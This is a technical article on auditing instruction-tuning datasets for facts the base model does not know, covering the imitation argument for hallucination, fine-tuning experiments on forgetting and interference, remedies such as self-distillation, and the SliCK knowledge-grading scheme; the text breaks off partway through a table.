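# Auditing alignment datasets for mismatch with the base model's own knowledge

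## How a demonstration can exceed what a model knows

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on example answers, some of which state facts the model never learned. An audit for knowledge mismatch is meant to find these examples before training, so that developers can remove or rewrite them. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to make up answers.

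A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or chunks of words). It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far (Lambert, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, 2026). In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model practises this prediction on an enormous body of text and picks up grammar, style and a great many facts. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Goldberg points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that a base model may respond to a question by answering it, adding more questions, or remarking that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in real text.

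Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on a much smaller collection of demonstrations, each of which pairs a question or instruction with the answer the model should imitate. When the demonstrations are instructions with answers, SFT is usually called instruction tuning. In another of his lectures, Lambert gives the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model. It replies with a full sentence naming George W. Bush and then adds the dates of his two terms. A demonstration of that kind teaches a manner of answering, but it also requires some facts, and SFT cannot train one without the other.

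The writer of a demonstration may be an expert, may have a search engine open, or may be a stronger model, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. None of these writers can see what the model in training knows. Here, a model "knows" a fact if pre-training left it in the parameters firmly enough that the model produces it when asked. Researchers can only estimate this from behaviour, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stick to What You Know*. One demonstration they examined correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, does not know. When they asked the model, all ten of its answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

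### The imitation argument

Why should a true answer do any harm? Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) gives a short derivation. Behaviour cloning means training a model to make expert demonstrations as probable as possible, and SFT is a case of it. Let *x* be the text that the demonstrator writes, and let *h* be something the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The demonstrator sees *h* and writes accordingly. The model has to match the same texts without seeing *h*, and the best it can do is to average over the possibilities:

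P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

P(h) is the probability the model gives to each possible value of the hidden fact, and P(x | h) is the probability that the demonstrator would write *x* if that value were true. Drawing a text from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* at random from P(h) and then writing what the demonstrator would have written after seeing it, so a good imitator presents a guess as if it were an observation.

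Suppose the question is when a minor poet died, and the model assigns a probability of one tenth to each of ten years. A demonstrator who knows the year always writes a plain sentence such as "She died in 1874." The formula therefore gives each of the ten possible sentences a probability of one tenth. It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, because this demonstrator would never write it, whatever the year. All ten sentences have the same plain, confident form, so the model can learn the form perfectly while still guessing the year.

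*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learned from the expert but cannot see where the prize is opens either box with probability 1/2. The error comes after this guess, if the model treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as the expert's choice was. It then predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still 1/2. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize was. In a written answer, a model would make the corresponding error if it guessed 1874 and then calculated the poet's age at death from that guess.

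The problem shrinks when the input reveals the hidden variable, as Ortega and colleagues also note. When a model summarises a document, for example, the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg likewise confines the argument to knowledge-seeking requests, where the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, and leaves out creative ones. The boundary is not quite that sharp, because even a request for a haiku presupposes knowledge of the form's three lines and syllable counts, as Becker and colleagues observe. Gao extends the argument from missing facts to missing skill: a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely, even if both have the same information.

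John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described the base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. A demonstration that gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to output facts from its graph, provided the graph already contains that one. But if the graph doesn't include *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, a demonstration that names it teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman expected the same effect in a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were true) more often.

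Suppose a demonstrator answers 100 questions correctly and confidently, but the base model knows only 60 of the answers. If the model learns to imitate the demonstrator, it will answer similar questions in the same confident wording, guessing at the 40 in 100 it doesn't know. If one guess in ten is right, 64 answers will be right and 36 wrong, and users won't be able to tell from the wording which are which. If the questions were yes-or-no and half the guesses were right, 20 answers would be wrong.

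The derivation describes a perfect imitator, and real training may not produce one. Goldberg concedes that a model might just memorise an unfamiliar question-answer pair, which he considers harmless but useless, since the aim is to generalise to new questions. He worries more about successful generalisation, because the general rule behind such pairs is to make something up. Readers of his post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so it could add the missing fact to the graph instead of teaching the model to make up answers. Schulman thought that a model can often tell which questions it knows the answers to, at least when they are simple, but training on 100 confident answers never rewards the model for using that ability.

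How much of this happens in practice has to be measured. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* and found that models hallucinated more as they learned unknown examples. However, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the harm to models forgetting facts they already knew.

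### The reverse mismatch

A demonstration can also reflect less knowledge than the model has. If a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, imitation teaches the model to withhold the answer. Goldberg raised this problem about open models trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI had trained its models to abstain when they lacked the answer. A different base model that imitates those abstentions learns to abstain on the questions the GPT model couldn't answer, which may not be the ones it can't answer itself.

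Gao describes a version with clarifying questions, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator keeps asking for information it does not need, then ignores the answers so as to decide as badly as the demonstrator would have. Gao considers this mismatch less dangerous than the reverse, which seems right for most uses, since a needless "I don't know" misleads fewer people than a false date does. But it wastes the model's knowledge and can make the model look less capable than it is. Both mismatches can also occur in one dataset, for example if the demonstrators know more than the model about law but less about chemistry.

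### What an audit does

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scorer rewards the good ones. Goldberg's reason was that nobody can keep facts the model doesn't know out of the demonstrations, because nobody knows which facts those are. An audit challenges that premise by trying to identify them.

An audit takes one base model, one dataset of demonstrations, and a test of knowledge, such as asking the model the same question many times. It gives each demonstration, or each claim within it, a score that estimates how well this model knows the content. Demonstrations that score below a chosen cut-off count as unknown examples. Unlike fact-checking, an audit doesn't test whether the content is true. The dark matter answer would pass a fact-check but fail an audit of Qwen3-4B-Base. A demonstration that repeats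 a false belief the model already holds could pass the audit.

An audit can make two kinds of error: it can pass a demonstration whose content the model does not know (a missed unknown), or flag one whose content the model does know (a false unknown). A crude audit of the same 100 questions might ask the base model each question once and pass the demonstration if the answers match. If the model correctly guesses 4 of the 40 answers it does not know, those become missed unknowns. If it also gives wrong answers to 3 of the 60 questions it knows, those become false unknowns. The audit then flags 39 demonstrations, 36 of them correctly.

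If the audit misses an answer the model doesn't know, the example stays in the training data and keeps training the model to guess. If the audit wrongly flags an answer the model does know, the developer may delete a good example. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" is worse, because it creates a reverse mismatch in which the example trains the model to deny knowledge it has.

Careful audits also produce false unknowns. One demonstration that Becker and colleagues audited states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Only the year was new in that claim, because another claim from the same answer stated that Warsaw was the capital, and the model passed it. Nine of the model's ten answers gave 1596. But the test questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the audit removed the claim.

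An audit's result holds for only one model because the line between known and unknown depends on the model, as Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty*. People define most other properties that developers care about, such as harmfulness, and the same answer is harmful whichever model gives it. Becker and colleagues ran the same audit on one dataset for two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo 3 7B. Of 39,853 claims that required knowledge, the audit classified 8,199 as unknown to Qwen and 7,685 as unknown to OLMo, about a fifth each. Even if the two lists overlapped as much as possible, 514 claims would be unknown to Qwen and known to OLMo, and the true disagreement may be much larger. Reusing a dataset filtered for one model to train another therefore risks discarding facts that the new model knows and keeping facts that it lacks.

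### Accuracy, abstention and honesty

Whether an audit helped depends on what you measure afterwards. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and abstention is the share on which it gives no factual answer. Honesty here means that the model says what it knows and admits what it doesn't, roughly as Yang and colleagues define it.

They score it in two parts, by comparing a model before and after training. The prudence score takes the questions that the earlier model could not answer correctly, sets aside any that the new model gets right, and gives the share of the rest on which the new model abstains. The over-conservativeness score takes the questions that the earlier model did answer correctly and gives the share on which the new model now abstains. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Applied to the 100 invented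 questions, with the 60 known answers as the ones the earlier model got right, the scores come out like this:

| Behaviour after training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Also withholds 15 answers it knows | 45 | 0 | 55 | 100% | 25% | 87.5% |
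| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The model that bluffs has the best accuracy of the four. It also has the same honesty score as a model that never answers, so an honesty score alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is.

Accuracy and error rates can also diverge in real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead by two points, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Some current benchmarks, such as the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, report accuracy and a hallucination rate separately.

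Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a second meaning of "honesty" in *The MASK Benchmark*, where a model is dishonest if it contradicts its own belief under pressure. They establish the belief by asking neutrally several times, and if the answers disagree, they record no belief and count no lie. A model that guesses a different year for the poet's death each time would not be lying by this standard, though it fails to admit that it doesn't know. Qwen's consistent answer of 27% for dark matter would be honest but inaccurate. Yang and colleagues, who infer knowledge from correct answers, would class that question as unknown to Qwen and want it to abstain.

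## What training on unknown facts does to a model

According to the imitation argument, confident demonstrations should teach a model to bluff on questions it can't answer. Experiments support this prediction. They also show that models that learn unknown facts get worse at questions they could answer before, a harm the argument doesn't predict.

### The mixture experiment

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the Wikidata database. Each question comes from a subject, a relation and an object, so "Paris", "located in" and "France" become "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". They sampled many answers to each question from the base model and labelled the question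 unknown if every answer was wrong. About 36% of the questions were unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 examples each from 12 relations, varying only the share of unknown examples, from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training example correctly. No subject or answer from the test set appeared in training, so questions the base model couldn't answer would stay wrong whatever the mixture. Differences in test score therefore had to come mostly from questions it could answer, so they read a lower score as more hallucination, meaning only wrong answers to questions the base model could answer before this training. The test score doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact or still holds it and fails to produce it.

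Models trained on more unknown examples had lower test accuracy at every training length, and the gap widened as training went on. The model trained only on unknown examples did worst, scoring 37.5% at its best and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On the test questions the base model had answered most reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained just as long on well-known examples still got 98.4% of those questions right.

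The "best" scores come from early stopping, which means keeping the model from the epoch at which it does best on a separate development set, usually between the 5th and the 10th. For each mixture, the researchers also trained a second model on the known examples alone, so a set with 25% unknown examples shrank by a quarter. With early stopping, the full and reduced sets gave almost the same accuracy, so the unknown examples had done almost no harm by that point. After 50 epochs the full set did worse than the reduced one, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. The reduced sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone didn't cause the drop.

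The timing makes sense because unknown examples do little damage until the model learns them, and it learns them more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it reproduced most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

Gekhman and colleagues put this into a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N)

N is the size of the training set, and N_known and N_unknown count the examples of each kind that the model has fitted so far. The two counts account for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). If half the training set is known and half unknown, and at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted all the examples, it gives 36.4%. The measured accuracies for the half-and-half set were 43.0% and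 38.8%, so the formula predicts the size of the fall roughly correctly, but its accuracies are a few points too low.

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks because its data points come from successive epochs of the same runs. In those runs, the number of fitted unknown examples rises with training time, and a regression can't fully separate their effects. The deletion test does separate them, so it is better evidence that the unknown examples cause the harm.

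Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on relations that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside 12 relations for this test but dropped five that they considered too similar to the training relations. For instance, they dropped "Where did [E] die?" because the training set asked where people were born. On the remaining seven, accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. The regression coefficients were also smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, with an R² of 0.95. Learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" apparently made the model worse at answering "Who founded Y?". The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without grounds.

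Early stopping may fix the problem without drawbacks for a single narrow task, but instruction tuning mixes many tasks, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that these may have different best stopping points. Their experiment used only one model and very short answers. Becker and colleagues have since reproduced the harm from training on unknown facts in long answers, by varying only the share of known claims in real instruction data.

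### What fills the gap

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the other half of the problem, the questions a model can't answer. When an example is familiar, the base model already associates the question with its answer, which makes the example easy to fit. An unfamiliar example offers no such help. The model can still lower its training loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by learning one "blind guess" for the lot:

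P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the answer attached to example *i*, and L is the training loss. P_unf is the distribution over answers that gives the lowest average loss on these examples when the same distribution is used for every question. In SFT, it is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that a tuned model falls back on P_unf whenever a question is unfamiliar.

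The cleanest test used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. One model was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. A second was trained on a set where this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C. The second model had learned how the answers to unfamiliar training questions were distributed and applied that pattern to new unfamiliar questions.

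The same thing happened with short written answers. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, its abstentions no longer tracked familiarity. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining carried the same penalty as a wrong answer, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Kang and colleagues (2025) later added supporting experiments on a second model, Mistral 7B.

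This is good evidence for the imitation argument. A model learns how to respond when it doesn't know an answer from the training examples whose answers it didn't know. It is less clear that the finding explains the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because learning to guess on unfamiliar questions shouldn't make a model worse on familiar ones, and the models that Kang and colleagues trained stayed mostly right on those.

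### Three explanations

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* compares three explanations for why a model stops correctly answering questions it could answer before fine-tuning. The first is a broad form of learned guessing. SFT rewards the model for answering every training question, whether or not it knows the answer, and the habit of guessing spreads to questions whose answers it did know. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones because the model's parameters can hold only so much. The third is interference, in which storing a fact about one thing disturbs the stored facts about similar things.

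Kaplan and colleagues first redesigned the mixture experiment to count lost facts directly. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained on the known facts alone, accuracy held steady and ended at about 96%. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower after training on the mixture than after training on known facts alone.

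Separating the explanations required new facts that differed in only one respect, so the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds, and the model learned all the new facts.

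Training on a million invented places with name-like names lowered held-out accuracy by up to 39 points. When the places had identifiers instead, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers made almost no difference. Accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like names and by about 4 with a million identifiers, whether the places belonged to real countries, made-up countries or random codes.

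They also tested names in between, by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifier. Before any training, they measured how similar the base model's hidden states for each kind of name were to those for real cities, using cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way). Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
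|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is evidence against the capacity explanation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored a million new facts and lost almost nothing. The 8,000 facts in a fine-tuning set would not exhaust its capacity.

The case against learned guessing is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues argue that both kinds of name expose the model to unknown facts equally, so a habit of answering without grounds should do equal damage. But identifiers are easy to recognise, so a model could learn to make up countries for strings that begin with "Loc_" without changing how it answers about ordinary names. It might do the same to a lesser degree with half-scrambled names. The stronger evidence against learned guessing is that the model knew the held-out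 facts reliably, and the models of Kang and colleagues didn't fall back on their guess on such facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also found some direct evidence of disturbance inside the model by tracking how far the hidden states for held-out subjects moved during training. These states shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whichever names the model was learning. The shift then stopped growing when the model was learning identifiers, but rose to about 11% when it was learning name-like places.

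In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuning them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models' recall of the original people collapsed. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this collapse. The researchers reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network with a single hidden layer, which suggests that it requires little more than new associations overwriting old ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the early collapse.

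Early stopping may not prevent all of the forgetting. These small models lost old facts before they had learned much about the new people, whereas PaLM 2-S performed best after several epochs. The difference may be that PaLM 2-S still had to learn a question format, and the gain from that could hide some early losses.

### The associative-memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory. Suppose the network stores facts in one large matrix W. Each subject *x* has a key k_x, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer *y* has an output direction u_y. Storing a fact means adding the product of the answer's direction and the subject's key:

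W = Σ_x u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for subject *x*. To look up a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's key and scores every possible answer:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

The model picks the answer with the highest score, which for Milan should be "Italy". If all the keys were at right angles to each other, each lookup would return exactly the fact stored under its key. In practice, the keys for similar subjects point in similar directions, so the lookup for Milan also returns a little of what the matrix stores about other cities.

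A training step on a new fact, with subject x_j and answer a_j, adds one more product to the matrix:

ΔW = η (u_a_j − ū_j) k_x_jᵀ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ū_j is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The step therefore pushes towards the new answer and away from whatever the model would have given. Its effect on the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* is a product of two parts:

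change in s_y(h) = η · u_yᵀ(u_a_j − ū_j) · k_x_jᵀk_h

The effect of learning one fact on the model's answer about another subject depends on the answers and on the overlap between the two keys, which are the model's representations of the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, in proportion to how similar its representations of the two places are.

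An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a wrong answer. Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and each new Greek place raises Milan's score for Greece by the amount of its overlap with Milan. If each overlap is 0.7, three new places raise that score to 5.1, and the model puts Milan in Greece. With overlaps of 0.05, the same error would take 41 new places.

Real training sets contain places from many countries, so the pushes partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. For the leftover disturbance Kaplan and colleagues derive

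Pr[forget h] ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m_h is the margin by which the right answer was ahead, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and S_h is the sum of the squared overlaps between *h* and all the new subjects. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, with closer ones and with a higher learning rate. It becomes less likely the more firmly the model held the old fact. That last prediction fits their data. Among facts that the 1.5B model had got right only some of the time, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, a bigger loss than on the reliable ones.

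The formula makes strong simplifications. It treats the keys as fixed during training, although the hidden states measurably moved. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, although each country in the experiments was the answer for thousands of places. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use it to predict which conditions do more harm, but not how much more.

The formula gets even the ranking wrong if the measured similarities are taken at face value. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S_h of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can give at most 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This is probably because all of a model's hidden states share some common component, which makes any two strings look more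 alike than they are for the purpose of storing facts. The experiments strongly support the claim that closer names do more harm. The formula is a plausible explanation, but it still lacks a good way to measure closeness.

### Two remedies that need no filtering

If the harm comes from interference, a developer might prevent it during training and leave the dataset alone. Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways.

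Self-distillation keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. In the controlled experiment they trained for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy of the model as a "teacher", and then trained on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual next-token loss, and L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's. With λ set to 1, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with about 15 points for ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% without L_distill.

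Four standard techniques for limiting how far or how freely the weights move left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, while self-distillation kept it at 91%. One possible reason, based on the memory formula, is that interference raises the probability of wrong answers. A penalty on the output acts directly on those probabilities, while a penalty on the weights treats all changes alike. In a further test, matching the teacher on only its 76 most probable tokens worked as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, but matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect.

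The second remedy is to train only part of the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts, the 1.5B model learned the question format and kept its held-out accuracy at 93%, but learned only 1% of the unknown facts. Training only the feed-forward parts caused as much forgetting as training the whole network. In the larger models, training all of the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, so the team had to limit training to a single type of attention matrix.

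The researchers then tested both remedies on a real instruction dataset, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each answer with a reference answer, and measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly in the earlier knowledge test.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred | Factual accuracy at the end | Change from the run's own start (points) |
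|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 |

The pattern matches the controlled experiment, but the effects are small. The loss of 2.6 points on 229 questions amounts to six questions. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the 7.4-point fall from the peak of 86.9%. Standard SFT reached that peak after three epochs, and its accuracy fell in the fourth. Stopping after three epochs, without either remedy, would have given the best factual accuracy of any run in the experiment. Preference scores for the same untrained model ranged from 37.8% to 39.8%, so the gap between self-distillation and standard SFT may be noise.

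Still, the Alpaca runs used unfiltered data, which makes self-distillation a serious alternative to auditing for protecting the model's existing knowledge. Self-distillation doesn't obviously address the other harm. A model that learns 93% of the unknown facts has still been trained to state things it had no basis for, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether it makes up answers more often when it lacks the knowledge.

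### Wording, attention and wholly unknown topics

In a November 2025 study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, so they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They used facts about half of those 2,000 people as known training examples and facts about the other half as test questions. In fine-tuning, they replaced the known examples for one attribute, such as birth year, with facts about the 1,000 people the model hadn't been trained on, and kept the examples for the other three attributes fully known.

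After three epochs, accuracy on birth years had fallen from 55% to 25%, and accuracy on the other attributes fell by similar amounts when each was the one with unknown answers. Accuracy elsewhere fell much less. A repeat with real questions from EntityQuestions lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points on the relation with unknown answers, 3 points on the other trained relations and 7 points on a broad sample of real-world questions. The loss on the other trained relations was probably small because the model was still being trained on known facts about them.

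The mix of known and unknown facts within each attribute mattered a great deal. Accuracy declined slowly at first if the training set kept some known birth years alongside the unknown ones, but even a few unknown birth years did severe damage if the researchers removed the known ones. This may explain why early stopping looked so safe for PaLM 2-S. Gekhman and colleagues drew the same share of unknown examples from every relation, so each relation kept some known examples in every mixture except the entirely unknown one. That mixture scored 37.5% even with early stopping, 6 points below a training set with the natural mix. Early stopping may therefore not protect a model when its training data includes a specialist topic it knows nothing about.

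Dang and colleagues also found a mechanism in attention. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the words around it. Accuracy fell along with attention to the name. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute and on real-world questions.

This seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found attention patterns "remarkably stable" and attributed the problem to the feed-forward layers. Both could be right about their own models, since one group used a pre-trained language model and the other a small network trained only on biographies. The freezing experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Training only the feed-forward layers caused the full loss, so the loss doesn't require the attention weights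 to change. But each attention layer works on the output of the feed-forward layers below it, so if that output shifts, the model can attend to the wrong words even if its attention weights stay the same.

In a last experiment, Dang and colleagues tested how the harm spreads from one task to another. It followed shared wording much more than shared meaning. They trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants with known people. Performance fell by 25.6 points on the original task, by 16.6 on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7 on questions with the same meaning in different words.

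### Can interference explain the harm to unrelated relations?

Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy fell even on relations that never appeared in training, and interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. Any explanation based mainly on interference must also account for that drop.

Interference might also explain why performance fell on relations that were not in the training data. In the memory formula, overlap depends on the subject, not the relation. The training relations included where things were founded and in which country works were created, while the unseen relations included who founded something, who wrote it and who performed it. Both sets concern organisations, books and songs. Gekhman and colleagues removed relations that asked for related facts and made sure that no individual subject appeared in both training and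 test, but they had no reason to remove similar kinds of subject. Learning where hundreds of obscure organisations were founded could well disturb a model's stored facts about other organisations. The wording overlaps too, since every question is a short template with a name in it. If interference is the cause, unseen relations should also suffer less than trained ones, as they did.

But nobody has tested this directly. All the invented places in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues belonged to a single relation, location to country, and their formula has no term for the relation. Learned guessing can explain a smaller loss on unseen relations equally well, if the habit weakens as questions become less like the training examples. A decisive test would teach a model unknown facts about random identifiers under one relation, then measure its recall of known facts under very different relations.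 Interference should cause almost no loss there, so if the loss persisted, learned guessing would be the better explanation.

Interference probably causes most of the loss of known facts within a relation. It is a reasonable but unproven explanation for losses across relations. The guessing that Kang and colleagues found is a separate effect, which determines how the model responds to questions whose answers it never knew.

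### What each explanation means for an audit

If limited capacity were the cause, an audit would only need to count new facts, and it would hardly be worth running, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned a million facts about random identifiers with little loss.

If training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, then every confident answer to a question the model doesn't know the answer to is a problem, whatever the topic. An audit should find as many unknown examples as it can and record how each answer is phrased, because the model will copy that phrasing when it doesn't know an answer. Unknown examples that hedge or abstain would be harmless or even useful. Missing a confident one matters more than it would if the harm came from interference, because each one teaches the model to guess.

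Measuring the risk of interference requires a different kind of score. An unknown fact is dangerous if its subject resembles many things the model knows, but nearly harmless if its subject is an arbitrary product code. Before training, an audit could compare the hidden state for each unknown subject with those for known subjects and rank the examples by overlap. None of these studies built such an audit, and the problems with the raw similarity numbers suggest that it would take some work to get right. The facts most at risk are those the model only half knows, so a test of whether filtering helped should include some of them.

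The results of Dang and colleagues also imply that scoring examples one at a time can miss the worst cases. A dataset that is 5% unknown overall could contain one topic that is entirely unknown. An audit should therefore group examples by topic and by question wording and look for groups with no known examples. Adding known examples to such a group may help as much as deleting the unknown ones. In a related test, Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. This brought the model close to one trained only on known facts, and the benefit extended to attributes that the final batch didn't cover.

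However, training only on the facts a model knows best can worsen its recall of facts it barely knows. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on reliably known facts, accuracy on barely known ones fell from around 16% to 4 or 5%, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left accuracy at about 14%.

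## Testing knowledge by sampling short answers

The most direct way to find out whether a base model knows a fact is to ask for it many times and count the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a grading scheme based on this method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), to sort the questions for their mixture experiment. Later studies have copied or adapted SliCK. It suits questions with short answers because a program can check each answer against a reference.

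### How SliCK grades a question

A base model may not answer a bare question, so SliCK puts four solved examples before each question. For instance, the question of what kind of work Ron Konopka does (the reference answer is "geneticist") comes after the occupations of four other people, including the film director Nicolas Roeg. The examples always come from the same relation as the question, so they show the model what kind of answer to give and how short to keep it.

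The choice of examples in the prompt can change the answer, so SliCK uses ten prompts per question, each with its own random set of four examples, and collects 17 answers from each prompt. One comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. The other 16 come from temperature sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. SliCK samples from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and uses a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's unadjusted probabilities (a temperature of 1) would.

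An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The grade then depends on one quantity:

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) = (answers that match *a*) / (all answers)

Here M is the base model, q is the question, a is the reference answer, and T is the temperature, where T = 0 means greedy decoding. SliCK estimates P_Correct once from the 10 greedy answers and once from the 160 sampled answers.

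| Grade | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of questions for PaLM 2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | 23% |
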